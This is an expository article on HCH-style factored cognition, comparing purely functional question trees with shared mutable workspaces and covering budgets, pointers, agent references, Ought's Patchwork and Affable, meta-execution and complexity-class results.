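# Shared mutable workspaces and purely functional decomposition in HCH-style systems

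## HCH and the tree in which subcalls only return answers

HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH", is a model of question answering in which a person can pass parts of a hard question to copies of themselves, and each copy can do the same. Paul Christiano's *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018, first posted in January 2016) defines it using a man named Hugh, who has a machine that answers every question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine at hand. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of himself, who can consult a further copy, and so on without limit. Later writers shorten Hugh to H, who may be a human or a model that imitates one. In either case, H is a bounded reasoner who handles a single small step.

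Christiano works on AI alignment, the problem of building AI systems that do what people want, and he was looking for a precise way to specify what a person would conclude after ideal reflection. There is also a practical motive. People train AI systems by demonstrating tasks or judging results, but some tasks, such as setting economic policy, are too large for anyone to demonstrate or judge well. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposes building a training signal for such tasks from easier pieces. H asks subquestions, copies of the current model answer them, and H combines the answers. The model then learns to imitate the combined system of H and the copies, and the process repeats.

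All of this assumes that hard thinking can be divided into small pieces. Ought, a non-profit research organisation, studied that assumption under the name factored cognition. In notes on a talk of May 2018, Ought defines the term as the research question of whether, and how, people can break complex cognitive tasks into small pieces that each make sense. The agents who handle the pieces "don't know the big picture", as Ought's *Progress update* (2018) of July puts it. Ought's *Factored Cognition* introduces the idea with a thought experiment in which somebody has 15 minutes to answer a question and may delegate up to 100 tasks to copies. Each copy also has 15 minutes, but the copies run so fast that their answers arrive immediately. If each copy can delegate to 100 more, 10,101 people work on the question for a total of about 2,500 hours, but none of them for more than 15 minutes.

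People disagree about how far such a tree could get. In the comments on Christiano's post, a reader called cousin_it asked about a tree with ten levels, in which each person makes ten queries and thinks for one day. That is 1.1 billion days of work, or about three million years. Christiano guessed that this might be enough to go from no calculus to general relativity, at least if messages could contain pointers (short references to data too large to write out). He added that it was hard to know and that most people were less optimistic. cousin_it was also less optimistic, arguing that a day is too short to become fluent even in calculus.

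### One multiplication, four workspaces

Ought's *Scalable mechanisms for solving cognitive tasks* treats H as a function from text to text that takes a question and returns an answer within 15 minutes. It assumes that H wants to help, remembers nothing of earlier questions and has the same background knowledge as every other copy. Ought presents these assumptions as simplifications; real workers differ and have their own motives.

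H works in a workspace that contains the question, a body with her notes, subquestions and their answers, and eventually her reply. A subcall is a question that one copy of H passes to another, and it opens a new workspace with the same structure. Ought's March 2018 write-up *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* shows the procedure on the task "What is 351 * 5019?"

The H at the top starts with that question and an empty body. She splits 351 into 300, 50 and 1, and asks "What is 300 * 5019?" Another copy of H opens a workspace containing only this question. She does not know that the 300 is part of 351, or that anyone plans to add something to her result. She returns 1505700, perhaps after subcalls of her own. The number appears under the question in the top workspace, but any notes she made do not. The top H asks about 50 * 5019 the same way. She works out 1 * 5019 herself,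 then asks for the sum of the three products in a last subquestion and submits the answer as her own.

| Workspace | What H sees on opening it | What H returns |
|---|---|---|
| Top | What is 351 * 5019? | 1761669 |
| Subcall for the hundreds | What is 300 * 5019? | 1505700 |
| Subcall for the tens | What is 50 * 5019? | 250950 |
| Subcall for the sum | What is 1505700 + 250950 + 5019? | 1761669 |

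The task is far too easy to need a tree, but it is useful as an example because every message fits on the page, so the reader can see exactly what each copy of H knew.

### Budgets, and what H does while she waits

Christiano's definition does not limit the number of copies, so a tree may never finish. Vaniver, a commenter on the post, pointed out that if H passes every question on unchanged, the result is an infinite tower that does no work. In a case cousin_it raised, an answer is so persuasive that any H who receives it also returns it. Every copy then behaves as the definition requires, even though the answer need not have anything to do with the question. Christiano agreed that when the chain of questions never ends, the definition fits a class of systems, even for one particular H.

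A budget closes this gap. Ought writes f(x, n) for a procedure that takes a task x and calls H at most n times; HCH is the limiting case in which n has no bound. Each workspace has a budget, and when H makes a subcall, she sets the most it may use from hers. The subcall returns its answer and the amount it used, which the system subtracts from her budget. With a budget of ten calls, the top H might allow four for 300 * 5019. If that branch uses three, she has seven left. Since every call uses some of the budget, the chain of questions must end, and if H always responds the same way to the same input, only one outcome is possible. (A persuasive bad answer can still occur, but some H has to write it first.) Mosaic, Ought's web app for question trees, measured budgets in time instead of calls. According to Ought's December 2018 *Progress update*, users used up a workspace's budget by working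 on it or passed some along with a subquestion.

If H's 15 minutes keep running while she waits for a subcall, the entire tree beneath her has to finish within that time, and she gains little by delegating. The ideal model avoids this problem because, as the commenter Rafael Harth put it, time freezes for the human until the subtree has its answer. Real people keep thinking while they wait, so Ought rejects the simplest remedy, stopping the clock, because it would give H extra time to think. Ought also considers making H write a short program in advance that combines the answers. "Add both answers to 5019" would work for the multiplication, but H could never look at an answer before deciding what to ask next.

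Ought prefers to pause the work at each subcall and have a different person resume it when the answer arrives. The new person doesn't know what the previous one was thinking, so each has to leave notes for the next. In the multiplication example, as many as four people may take turns as the top H. The second sees the original question, the subquestion about 300 and the answer 1505700, and has to work out what to ask next. If the first had left a note reading "351 = 300 + 50 + 1", the second wouldn't have to guess.

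Ought's talk defines this precisely. A context is an immutable version of a workspace. H maps a context to an action, and a separate transition function turns the context and the action into new contexts. Asking a subquestion produces a successor to the parent's context, which now refers to the subquestion, and the first context of the new workspace. A workspace therefore seems to grow, but nobody overwrites anything. Ought wanted this design because it prevents hidden state from building up in anyone's head over hours of work. Each action is paired with the information that prompted it, which is the data needed to train a model to imitate H.

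### What "purely functional" means

A function in programming is pure if the same input always gives the same output and computing it has no other effect or, in the words of ploeh blog's *Functional architecture* (2018), if it "is deterministic and has no side effects". A printed multiplication table behaves this way, because anyone who looks up 7 * 8 finds 56 and leaves the table unchanged. A ticket dispenser in a waiting room is impure because pressing the same button gives one person 41 and the next person 42, and each press changes what the following person gets. A purely functional tree is a decomposition in which a subcall's only effect on the rest of the tree is the answer it returns to its caller.

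People fit this description only in part. Software can prevent side effects by keeping workspaces separate, but it cannot make two workers give the same answer to a question, so "same input, same output" is an idealisation when H is human. The input must also include the budget, since H may answer better with a larger one. Ought is willing to treat a Google or Wikipedia lookup as functional if the facts change slowly compared with the time the problem takes. A conversation with a user is not functional, because each message changes the situation.

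One impure call makes every call that led to it impure. As ploeh blog explains, a pure function cannot invoke an impure activity, because it would take on that activity's side effect. If one copy of H deep in the tree writes on a page that outsiders read, every call that led to that copy has an effect besides returning its answer.

One benefit of the restriction is that subcalls can run in parallel. Hughes (1984) observes in *Why Functional Programming Matters* that without side effects the order of execution is irrelevant. Two copies of H can work on 300 * 5019 and 50 * 5019 simultaneously or in either order, since neither can alter what the other sees. The sum has to wait because its question contains their answers. Elapsed time therefore depends on the longest chain of dependent questions, not the number of workspaces. If the 10,101 people in Ought's thought experiment worked at normal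 speed, one after another, they would need those 2,500 hours. If everyone asked all 100 subquestions at once, they would need 45 minutes, or 15 minutes per level. The one complication is that a parent who starts two subcalls together must set aside part of her budget for each before she knows what either will leave over.

A subcall can also be checked alone. Someone who doubts the answer 1505700 needs only the question "What is 300 * 5019?" to check it. Christopher Strachey, quoted in HaskellWiki's *Referential transparency*, similarly observed that to evaluate an expression, one needs to know only the values of its parts. If the copy of H had consulted a page that others edit, the checker would also need that page as it stood at the time. Separate checks miss a bad division of the work, though. Ought worries about trees in which no step looks wrong to the person taking it, yet the result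 is wrong.

Subcalls can influence each other only through their parent. Suppose the first copy of H swaps two digits and returns 1507500. The copy who does the addition will then get 1763469, which is the correct sum of the numbers she was given. The wrong number reached her because the top H, who could have stopped it, wrote it into her question. A mistake made d levels down has to get past d such people before it reaches the final answer, which offers some protection, but only if they check what they receive instead of just copying it.

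Ought keeps data functional for a related reason, which is to make H's job easy to state: "Return what is most helpful to the agent that instantiated you." If H could also change things that distant copies rely on, this instruction wouldn't specify her obligations to them. Budgets are kept separate for the same reason. A single counter for the whole tree would be simpler, but a copy in one branch could then affect another branch by using up its budget, rather than through an answer.

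### Where the plain tree falls short

In the plain tree, every message is text that one H writes and another reads, and each H has 15 minutes. Ought gives sorting a list of a million elements as an example of a task this rules out. At one element per second, H gets through 900 elements in 15 minutes, and the full list would take more than eleven days. Splitting the job does not help, because the top H would have to read the list to copy its parts into subquestions, and the sorted list that comes back is as long as the original. H also cannot ask why a character in a novel crashed the car if the question has to contain the novel. Pointers remove this limit on message length.

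Another weakness is that siblings, copies of H with the same parent, cannot share what they find directly. Vaniver describes a tree working on a mathematical conjecture. The top H asks for lemmas A, B and C, the copy working on A asks for smaller lemmas, and the copies below do the same. Information moves only up and down the tree, normally when a call begins or ends, so the tree could end up proving the same lemma thousands of times because it is useful in many places. For a discovery under A to help the copy working on B, every copy on the way up has to think it worth reporting, and the top H has to include it in B's question. That works only if B has not started yet. Running A and B in parallel, which purity permits, is faster but prevents this sharing, so work gets repeated.

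H cannot ask her parent anything either. If she is asked "What is the size of a football field?", she must guess which sport and which unit, or use her one answer to say that the question is unclear. The parent can then ask a better question, but a new copy of H will answer it, with no memory of the first attempt.

Christiano and colleagues concede that solving the pieces of an interesting problem independently can be much less efficient than considering it whole. They reply that the tree only generates training data, one level at a time, and that the trained model can learn a more holistic method. This is a fair defence of their training scheme, but it doesn't apply to a system that answers questions by running the tree itself.

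Finally, H cannot improve an answer once she has submitted it. Her workspace terminates and her work is "set in stone", in Ought's phrase, which makes sense insofar as the caller wants to take the answer and move on. A caller with doubts can ask again, but the new copy starts with an empty body and without her predecessor's notes, so a small correction may take as much work as the original answer. This hardly matters for arithmetic, but it matters more for a task such as deciding how to invest $100,000 for the greatest social good, where a first answer is likely to be poor and a second look would help. Ought's talk mentions a related difficulty with solving a problem from halfway through a mathematics textbook. An ordinary reader would have built up concepts by doing the earlier exercises, but nobody in the tree has done them, and Ought was not sure how to replace that experience with something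 written down.

### What "shared memory" can mean

The obvious remedy for these weaknesses is to let copies of H share something, but "shared memory" covers arrangements with quite different effects.

Many copies of H can read immutable data, but none can change it. Revising it creates a new object and leaves the old one intact. For example, a million-element list can be passed by reference, and sorting it produces a second list. The tree stays purely functional because the list is part of the input, so the same question about the same list gets the same answer no matter when H considers it.

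Mutation changes content in place, so everyone who holds a reference sees the new version. Suppose that copies of H are calculating 351 * 5019 and look up the number 5019 on a shared page, and that somebody corrects it to 5091 halfway through. The copy with the hundreds has already returned 1505700. The copy with the tens reads the new number and returns 254550, and the top H adds 5091, for a total of 1765341. Every copy has calculated correctly, but the total is neither 351 * 5019 nor 351 * 5091, which is 1786941. The result now depends on the order of work, so a checker needs to know when each copy read the page. The person who made the correction has also influenced the result without going through any parent. With immutable data, the correction would have been a new page, and copies with the old reference would all have kept using 5019, even though somebody already knew it was wrong.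 Mutation lets copies that are still working see a correction, but this is also how a single calculation can end up mixing old and new values.

How long something lasts is separate from whether it changes. A stored answer reused when the same question recurs outlasts the call that produced it, but it can be immutable. A scratchpad that one copy of H keeps overwriting is mutable, but if nobody else sees it and it vanishes when she replies, the tree around her is as pure as before. A persistent workspace both lasts and changes, since it can still be improved after it has returned an answer. The name is unfortunate because programmers already use "persistent data structure" for one that keeps its old versions when it is modified.

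## Pointers, agent references and cached answers: sharing data that never changes

A pointer is a short reference that stands for data too long to write out. H can pass on a pointer without opening it, so copies of H can work on immutable data that none of them could read in full, such as a list of a million elements. A pointer can also refer to an agent.

### Locked and open pointers

Ought builds pointers from nested messages, in which H puts square brackets around any part of a question that she wants to hide from the recipient at first. To multiply 351 by 5019, the top H would write "What is [300] * [5019]?" The copy who receives this sees "What is #1 * #2?" She knows she has to multiply two numbers, but not what they are.

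She can open #2 and see 5019. She can also leave a pointer locked and use it in a subquestion, such as "Is #1 equal to 1?" If the answer is yes, she can reply with #2 and solve the problem without reading either number. Whoever answers the subquestion has to open #1 but doesn't need to know that the question is part of a multiplication problem.

Hiding such short numbers saves no reading. Pointers start to matter when the data is too long for one person to read, such as the novel in Ought's example. The novel is stored as a linked list, a chain of small items that each hold one piece of the data and a pointer to the next item. H receives the question "Summarize the book #1", which is four words long no matter how long the novel is. When she opens #1, she sees the first sentence, "Who is John Galt?", and a pointer #2. Opening #2 shows her another sentence and a pointer #3.

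The example stops after three sentences, but H could continue by reading 20 sentences, asking another copy to summarise everything from the next pointer onwards, and merging the two summaries. A novel of 8,000 sentences would then need a chain of 400 copies. No copy could start in the middle, because the only pointer to each sentence is stored beside the sentence before it.

A different arrangement of the same text shortens the chain. Suppose the novel has 20 parts, each with 20 pages of 20 sentences, and the top H has a pointer to each part. She can ask for all 20 summaries at once, and the copies below her can do the same with their pages. This takes 421 copies, but the longest chain is three copies long. But the copy who reads page 200 doesn't know who the characters are, so she may need a pointer to earlier pages and some budget for asking about them.

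### References to agents

H can also hold a pointer to an agent, which lets her ask follow-up questions. Ought separates creating an agent from sending her a message. The command "instantiate" gives H a reference, @1, to an agent who has seen nothing yet. H sends @1 the question "What is the size of a football field?" and receives an answer and a new reference, @2, to the agent as she is after the exchange. If H then sends @2 the message "What about a soccer field?", H gets a second answer and a reference @3.

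| Reference | What the agent remembers | A message that would make sense to her |
|---|---|---|
| @1 | Nothing | What is the size of a football field? |
| @2 | The football question and her reply | What about a soccer field? |
| @3 | Both questions and both replies | Which of the two is larger? |

H still has all three references and can send each as many messages as she likes. If she asks @2 for the football field in square feet, she gets a reference @4 to an agent who remembers the football field and the conversion but has never heard of the soccer field. Conversations can therefore branch without affecting each other.

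This lets a caller who doubts an answer question an agent who remembers giving it. In the example, the agent gives the area of an American football field as 4,351 square metres, which looks like a slip, since a field with its end zones covers about 5,351. If H points this out to @2, she receives a reference to an agent who knows the correct figure, but anyone else who asks @2 will still reach the uncorrected agent.

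Messages can also contain references to agents. In another of Ought's examples, H asks @1 to let @2 and @3 debate a question and return a list of their arguments. @1 runs the debate by passing messages back and forth, and receives a new reference after each reply. The H who asked for the debate gets the list, but her @2 and @3 still refer to the agents as they were before the debate.

Immutable references therefore let siblings share only what existed before they started work. Suppose two copies of H are trying to prove different lemmas and both hold @2. One of them finds a useful result and tells @2 about it, which gives her a new reference, @5. Her sibling still holds @2, who doesn't know the result, so it has to reach him through their parent, as in the plain tree.

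A computer can save a model's state and restart from it any number of times, but Ought points out that nobody can do this with a human worker. Ought instead uses the recorded workspace in place of the worker's mental state, and a new person continues from it, as happens when work pauses at a subcall. If H sends @2 two different messages, two people may handle them, so the notes have to put different readers in roughly the same frame of mind. In the example, the notes include the length of the field, 109.1 metres, which a successor could reuse.

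Follow-ups also don't fit the original layout of a workspace, which had room for only one question and one reply. Ought suggests recording a workspace as a running sequence of the messages H receives and the actions she takes.

A user outside the system is harder to fit in, because nobody can return her to an earlier state by opening a workspace. Ought proposes a "resource pointer", written &1, that nobody can copy. If H gives &1 to a subcall, H loses it. Sending a message to &1 uses it up, and the user's reply comes with a new pointer, &2. Only one copy of H can talk to the user at a time, which prevents two copies from holding conflicting conversations with her.

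### Different uses of "weak" and "strong"

The idea of sending follow-up messages to agents comes from strong HCH, Christiano's extension of the original model. According to *Epistemology of HCH*, people now call the original model weak HCH, but some writers use plain "HCH" for the stronger version.

They also disagree about what makes it stronger. For some, the important difference is that a caller in strong HCH can return to a copy of H for further dialogue, whereas in weak HCH the copy disappears after she answers. Evan Hubinger instead distinguishes the two by what messages can contain. In his *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* (2020), weak HCH takes and returns finite strings of ordinary language, while strong HCH can also take and return pointers to any amount of text, which can contain further pointers. His strong version doesn't need agents who remember anything. He uses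 the distinction to compare the problems each version can solve, and *Weak HCH accesses EXP* later raised his estimate for the weak one.

In the simplest terminology, copies in weak HCH exchange only plain text, while messages in strong HCH may also contain pointers to data or agents. Some explanations of strong HCH add an external memory that every agent can read and write. This is a much bigger change because it introduces mutation, which the pointers and agent references described above don't require.

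### How Patchwork works

Ought's *Patchwork* is a small command-line program that implements many of these ideas. A user types a question, and the program shows her a series of contexts, which are the immutable versions of a workspace. Each context displays the question, a scratchpad for notes and any subquestions asked so far. It also has a pointer to the previous version, if there is one.

The answers to subquestions start out locked. The pointer $a1 refers to the answer to the first subquestion, and $w1 refers to the workspace that produced it. H can therefore inspect the reasoning behind an answer, or pass $w1 to another copy and ask her to do so.

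H can take one of four actions: ask a subquestion, replace the contents of the scratchpad ("scratch"), open a pointer ("unlock") or answer the question ("reply"). Here is how the multiplication might begin.

| Context | Scratchpad | First subquestion | H's action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Empty | None | scratch 351 = 300 + 50 + 1 |
| 2 | 351 = 300 + 50 + 1 | None | ask What is [300] * [5019]? |
| 3 | 351 = 300 + 50 + 1 | Asked, answer locked | unlock $a1 |
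| 4 | 351 = 300 + 50 + 1 | Answer is 1505700 | scratch 300 is done, 50 and 1 remain |
| 5 | 300 is done, 50 and 1 remain | Answer is 1505700 | ask What is [50] * [5019]? |

Each change that looks to H like an edit to the scratchpad creates a successor context. In context 5, a new note replaces the one about 351, but the old note remains in the earlier version of the workspace, which H can reach by following the pointers back.

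A context is a view of a workspace plus a list of the pointers open in that view. The links between workspaces preserve notes and subquestions but not which pointers were open, so a later reader can't always tell what H had seen when she acted. Ought therefore describes Patchwork's ability to inspect its own work as a weak form of reflection. In full reflection, H could use a command to get a pointer to the entire tree of workspaces, possibly including those above her own. This would help a copy of H who has to give the size of a football field and doesn't know which unit her parent wants. In Ought's example, she asks a subquestion about the context that led to hers and learns, without interrupting her parent, that square metres would be most useful.

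Patchwork keeps its data in a content-addressed store, so identical contents share one address. If two copies of H in distant branches write the same sentence, the second receives the address of the first copy's text. In-place editing would make little sense in such a store, because changed content becomes a new entry. The store also makes it easy to check whether a context has appeared before.

### Answers that H can use before they exist

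Patchwork gives a subquestion's answer an address, or pointer, as soon as H asks the question, before anyone has answered it. H can put this pointer into her next subquestion and keep working. She has to wait only if she unlocks the pointer, in which case the program holds back her successor context until the answer is ready. Programmers call this lazy evaluation, which means the system delays work until something else needs the result.

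In the multiplication, the top H could ask about 300 * 5019 and 50 * 5019 and immediately ask for the sum of $a1, $a2 and 5019. In the plain tree, she had to receive both products before she could write that last question. The addition still can't finish until the products arrive, but H no longer has to copy them from one message into another. This saves time and means she can't swap two digits while copying. But because she never sees the products, she also loses a chance to notice if someone else has swapped digits.

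Lazy evaluation may also reduce the total work. Ought suggests delaying a subtask until its result is needed, then doing it only in as much detail as the consumer requires. If H requests five possible solutions and the first is good enough, nobody needs to work out the other four.

A pointer to a future answer is awkward if the answer never comes, which might happen because the question makes no sense or the person handling it runs out of budget. Patchwork has no way to mark an answer as failed, and its documentation warns that someone could end up with the question "What is 7 * [I can't answer that question]?" One proposed solution is to prepare for both outcomes when H asks a question. The system would proceed with whichever outcome seemed more likely and, if that turned out to be wrong, go back and discard the work that depended on it. Processors do something similar when they predict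 which branch of a program will run next.

### Caching and the length of a list

Caching means storing an answer and reusing it whenever the same input recurs. Patchwork caches individual actions, on the assumption that H is a pure function from contexts to actions. When someone acts in a context, the program records the action. If an identical context comes up again, the program repeats that action without asking anyone.

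Two human workers might well have acted differently in that context. With a cache, the system reuses the first worker's action whenever the context recurs, even if that action was wrong. In a sense, the cache makes the assumption true, because the same input now always produces the same action.

Caching is much more powerful with pointers. If H acts without opening a pointer, her action can't depend on the data behind it, so the system can reuse that action for any data. Ought illustrates this with the question "What is the length of list #1?" H's side of the procedure has only six steps.

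| What H has learned so far | What she does next |
|---|---|
| Nothing beyond the question | Asks whether #1 is empty |
| #1 is not empty | Asks for the remainder of #1 |
| The remainder is #2 | Asks for the length of #2 |
| The length of #2 is #3 | Asks for 1 + #3 |
| The sum is #4 | Replies with #4 |
| #1 is empty | Replies with 0 |

These steps fill two workspaces, one for a non-empty list and one for an empty list, which together cover lists of any length. Given a list with three elements, H removes the first and asks for the length of the rest. The copy who receives that question sees the shorter list as her own #1, so her context is identical to her parent's and the cache repeats the parent's actions. This removes one element at a time until the list is empty, where somebody has to reply 0 once. The additions then give 1, 2 and 3.

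For a list with n elements, the system opens n + 1 of these workspaces and takes 5n + 2 actions. Three elements take 17 actions and a million take 5,000,002, but people have to supply only six of them in either case. The smaller questions need answers too, though many of those are just as repetitive. To find out whether a list is empty, a copy of H opens #1 and sees either nothing or two locked pointers, one to the first element and one to the rest, so every non-empty list looks the same to her.

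This works only while H keeps the elements locked. Suppose a question refers to a number from 000 to 999. If H leaves it locked, the cache needs one entry for her next action, and that entry can be reused whatever the number is. If she opens the number, the cache may need a thousand entries, one for each number she might see.

Caching also helps with the problem Vaniver raised, where a tree proves the same lemma thousands of times. If every branch asks for the lemma in the same words, one proof serves them all. Branches that phrase it differently don't benefit, though Ought suggests that machine learning could help by recognising questions that mean the same thing. Even with better matching, a cache only responds to questions, so a copy of H who doesn't think to ask for a lemma won't learn that someone has already proved it.

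Budgets make cached answers harder to reuse. H sees her remaining budget, so the same question with 37 calls left and with 38 calls left produces two different contexts. Ought considers rounding the budget H sees to the nearest power of ten, or putting it behind a pointer that she can ask about. A third option is to replace exact matching of contexts with a model that predicts H's action in similar ones.

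Patchwork itself has no budgets, so if H answers a question by asking the same question again, the cache could repeat her action forever without human involvement. The program needs a special check to catch such loops.

### Affable's two examples

Derek Elkins, an engineer at Ought, used Affable, the successor to Patchwork, to test how much human work it would take to automate an arbitrary computation. Ought describes Affable as effectively an interpreter for a simple functional language, except that people supply the code bit by bit, when the program needs it. Affable can export the cached actions as reasonably readable Haskell code.

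Elkins used the lambda calculus, a minimal language in which everything is a function and which can express any computation. For example, the term λx.x is the function that returns its input. Elkins evaluated terms by following the rules of a CEK machine, a standard interpreter design. At each step, the machine tracks the expression it is evaluating, the current values of the variables and what remains to be done.

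He asked Affable what two terms evaluate to and supplied the necessary actions by hand:

- (λx.x)(λy.y) applies the function that returns its input to another function of the same kind. The result is λy.y.
- (λx.λy.x)(λw.w)(λz.z) takes two inputs and returns the first. The result is λw.w.

Ought reports that after these two examples, Affable could evaluate every other lambda term without human help, including exponentiation (with numbers represented as functions) and programs that never stop. Elkins checked the result by reading the stored actions as code, which is stronger evidence than a few correct answers would be.

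Two terms are probably enough because a CEK machine has only a few kinds of step, and the examples use all of them. In the first term, the machine looks up the variable it stored most recently. In the second, it has to look past y to find x. A longer program repeats these steps in a different order, and no step requires H to read the whole program.

The test shows that a finite amount of human work can automate unlimited computation. But Elkins already knew the machine's rules and only had to carry them out. Nobody has comparable rules for deciding how to invest $100,000 for the greatest social good. Most of the difficulty is in finding a way to divide up that kind of question, and the lambda calculus avoids it.

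### Meta-execution

In the schemes described so far, H reads the question in front of her, even if parts of it are locked. Meta-execution, another of Christiano's proposals, locks the question as well, so H decides what the system should do next without seeing the whole input.

Ought explains meta-execution as a substitution. In an ordinary tree, H sees a context and chooses an action. Meta-execution replaces her with a procedure that puts the entire context behind a pointer and asks a second tree, "What action should we take in context #1?" Real copies of H work in the second tree. When they agree on an action, the first tree carries it out and the procedure starts again with the new context. If M<sup>H</sup> is a system that makes calls to H, meta-execution turns it into M<sup>M<sup>H</sup></sup>, in which every call to H becomes a call to a system of Hs.

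For the multiplication, the H at the top of the second tree sees only that question and the pointer. She might ask what kind of task #1 is and learn that it is a multiplication of two numbers. She might then ask whether the first number has more than one digit and, if it does, ask for its parts. Once she has a pointer to the parts, she can reply that the system should multiply the first part by the second number. The next question in the first tree is then 300 * 5019, although she has read neither 351 nor 5019.

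Some copy of H has to look at the data, but it may see very little of it. Ought's example stores a question as a first word and a pointer to the remaining words, and each word as a first letter and a pointer to the remaining letters, so one copy of H might see only the letter "R". The chosen action can also be returned as a structure of pointers, which the system turns into ordinary text by asking small questions, such as what the first character is.

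This indirection means H has to answer many more calls. If a task takes 20 actions and the second tree needs 50 calls to choose each one, H has to answer 1,000 calls instead of 20. Caching avoids some of these calls, because an action that doesn't depend on the whole context is valid in many other contexts. If the H in the example never reads the numbers, her way of starting a multiplication works for any pair of them.

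The other reason for the indirection is that some inputs might make H behave badly if she read them in one piece. A commenter, Donovan, asked whether pointers and delegation mainly make the system more capable, while the indirection mainly makes it more secure. He also guessed that without the indirection, the tree would start from the particular question somebody wants answered, instead of from the general question of what the agent should do next.

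With a small change, the same method gives a system something like memory. The context includes the agent's current state, and the reply includes both an action and the next state. For a conversation with a user, Ought would give the system a pointer to the transcript and another to its state, and ask what message to send and which state to end in. After the user replies, the system receives a new task with a longer transcript. From the outside it seems to remember the conversation, but each task is a separate computation that changes nothing. The drawback is that every message restarts the computation from the top, though caching can help where H never opened the new part of the transcript.

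### Revising work without editing it

A purely functional system also deals with its own mistakes by starting again. Suppose H asks a question, a large tree of copies works on it, and her successor realises the question should have been different. The successor can't edit the question, but in Patchwork she can ask a corrected one and include a pointer to the old computation. The copies who receive it can look through the earlier workspaces and reuse whatever still applies. The same approach works for repeating a question with a bigger budget or asking it about a slightly different object.

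This kind of reuse takes effort, because someone has to find the parts that are still valid, and the cache will not match a question that H has reworded. The new computation also does not affect anyone already relying on the old one. Ought thought that more work might make re-asking as convenient as editing, and was prepared to reconsider allowing real edits if immutable questions and pointers turned out not to simulate them well.

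## What pointers and mutation add: solvable problems and the cost of solving them

Ought was unsure whether immutable questions and pointers could replace real edits. Complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time and memory needed to solve them, answers part of this question. In principle, a tree with immutable pointers can solve every problem that a computer can solve, so edits cannot make more problems solvable. They can only reduce the time or memory a solution takes, and the size of the reduction depends on the setting.

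### Classes of problem

The theory is about how the work of answering a yes/no question grows with n, the length of the question. Growth is polynomial if the work stays below some fixed power of n, such as n², and exponential if n appears in the exponent, as in 2ⁿ. For a question of 100 symbols, n² is 10,000 and 2ⁿ is a number with 31 digits.

| Class | What a computer needs to solve its problems | Example |
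|---|---|---|
| P | Polynomial time | Is this list in alphabetical order? |
| PSPACE | Polynomial memory, for as long as it takes | Can the first player force a win in a game of n moves? |
| EXP | Exponential time | Does this program accept its input within 2ⁿ steps? |
| R | Any amount of time and memory, as long as it always finishes | Is this statement about adding whole numbers true? |

Each class contains the ones above it. PSPACE lies inside EXP because a computer with 100 bits of memory has only 2¹⁰⁰ possible memory contents, and if it runs for longer than that without halting, it repeats itself forever. R contains every decidable problem, meaning one that some program always halts on with the right answer. Mathematicians have proved that EXP is larger than P, but not that PSPACE is.

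In *Alignment proposals and complexity classes*, Hubinger replaces H with a polynomial-time algorithm. He assumes that the model H consults is optimal, meaning that it answers any question as H would with the model's help. A scheme "accesses" a class if, for every problem in the class, H has a strategy that makes any optimal model answer correctly. The proofs give only lower bounds, so a scheme may be stronger than the class listed for it suggests, as weak HCH turned out to be.

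H's time limit depends on the length of the original question, not the length of the question each copy receives. Otherwise questions could grow a little at each level without end, and plain text would be enough for any computation.

### Running a machine one step per question

All of Hubinger's constructions have H simulate a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer. The machine has a tape divided into cells, a head over one cell at a time, and a small number of internal states. At each step it reads the symbol under the head, and a fixed table specifies the symbol to write, the new state, and whether the head stays put or moves one cell left or right.

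For example, a machine can test whether a row of 1s has an even length by crossing them off from left to right and switching between the states "even" and "odd". Given 111, it does the following.

| Steps taken | State | Tape to the left | Symbol under the head | Tape to the right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | even | nothing | 1 | 1 1 |
| 1 | odd | X | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | even | X X | 1 | nothing |
| 3 | odd | X X X | blank | nothing |

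On the fourth step, the machine finds a blank while in the state "odd" and rejects the input.

The simplest way for a tree to run this machine is to put an entire row of the table into each question. A copy of H reads the row, works out the next one and passes it to another copy. The copy who reaches "accept" or "reject" returns that word, and every copy above her returns it too. Each copy does one step and is right if the copy below her is right, so the answer is correct by induction from the last step back to the first. The method works whenever the tape is short enough to copy, so weak HCH can solve everything in PSPACE.

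A machine that runs for 2¹⁰⁰ steps may use more tape than any H could read. The number of a step is still short, though, since 2¹⁰⁰ has 31 digits. Hubinger's later proof for weak HCH therefore leaves the tape out of the questions. A copy may receive one of two kinds of question:

- What are the state and the symbol under the head after i steps?
- What symbol is j cells to the right of the head after i steps? (A negative j means cells to the left.)

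To answer the question about the state, H asks for the state and head symbol after i − 1 steps and for the symbols on either side of the head at that time. Only these facts can affect the next state and the next symbol under the head. To find a symbol elsewhere on the tape, she asks for the previous state and head symbol, works out how the head moved, and asks what was in the same cell one step earlier. Every question is now short, so weak HCH can solve every problem in EXP.

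The published construction has two minor errors. First, if the head has just left the cell in question, H is supposed to return the symbol that the head found there, but the machine may have overwritten it. After one step of the example, the cell to the left of the head contains X, and the published rule would return 1. H should return the symbol the machine wrote, which she can look up in the machine's table without asking another question. Second, the tape starts blank, so the machine never receives its input. H can copy the initial symbols from the original problem, which every question includes. Neither correction makes the questions much longer or affects the result. A commenter on Hubinger's post sketched a similar proof in which the questions refer to fixed cells instead of positions relative to the head. H then asks whether the head was at a cell one step earlier, so she has an obvious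 place to account for the overwriting.

With pointers, H can pass the tape along again without writing it out. Each question contains the state, the symbol under the head, and pointers to the tape on the head's left and right. Each side is a linked list that starts with the cell nearest the head. When the head moves right, H creates a new item containing the symbol just written and a pointer to the old left side. She then opens the right side to get the next symbol and a pointer to the rest. Each step takes the same small amount of work however long the tape has become. Strong HCH can therefore simulate any machine that eventually halts, so it can solve every problem in R.

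Hubinger describes the lists as doubly linked, with every item pointing to both neighbours. Immutable items can't easily do this, because the item created first would need a pointer to a neighbour that didn't exist yet. Single links are enough here, since the head only moves to adjacent cells.

This construction never changes an existing object, so immutable pointers are enough to solve every decidable problem, and mutation adds none. If H is an algorithm, mutation can't let the system solve an undecidable problem either, because an ordinary computer could simulate the copies of H and their shared pages. Pippenger (1997) notes the same equivalence in *Pure versus Impure Lisp*. Lisp is a programming language that stores data in linked pairs, and its programs compute the same functions from text to text with or without the commands that change a pair in place.

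### What the result assumes about pointers

In the proof for strong HCH, H can copy a pointer without any work, however many objects exist. In a real store, a pointer needs 20 bits to distinguish a million objects and 100 bits to distinguish 2¹⁰⁰, and H can handle both. But if a computation creates so many objects that their addresses are too long for H to read, she can no longer pass the tape along.

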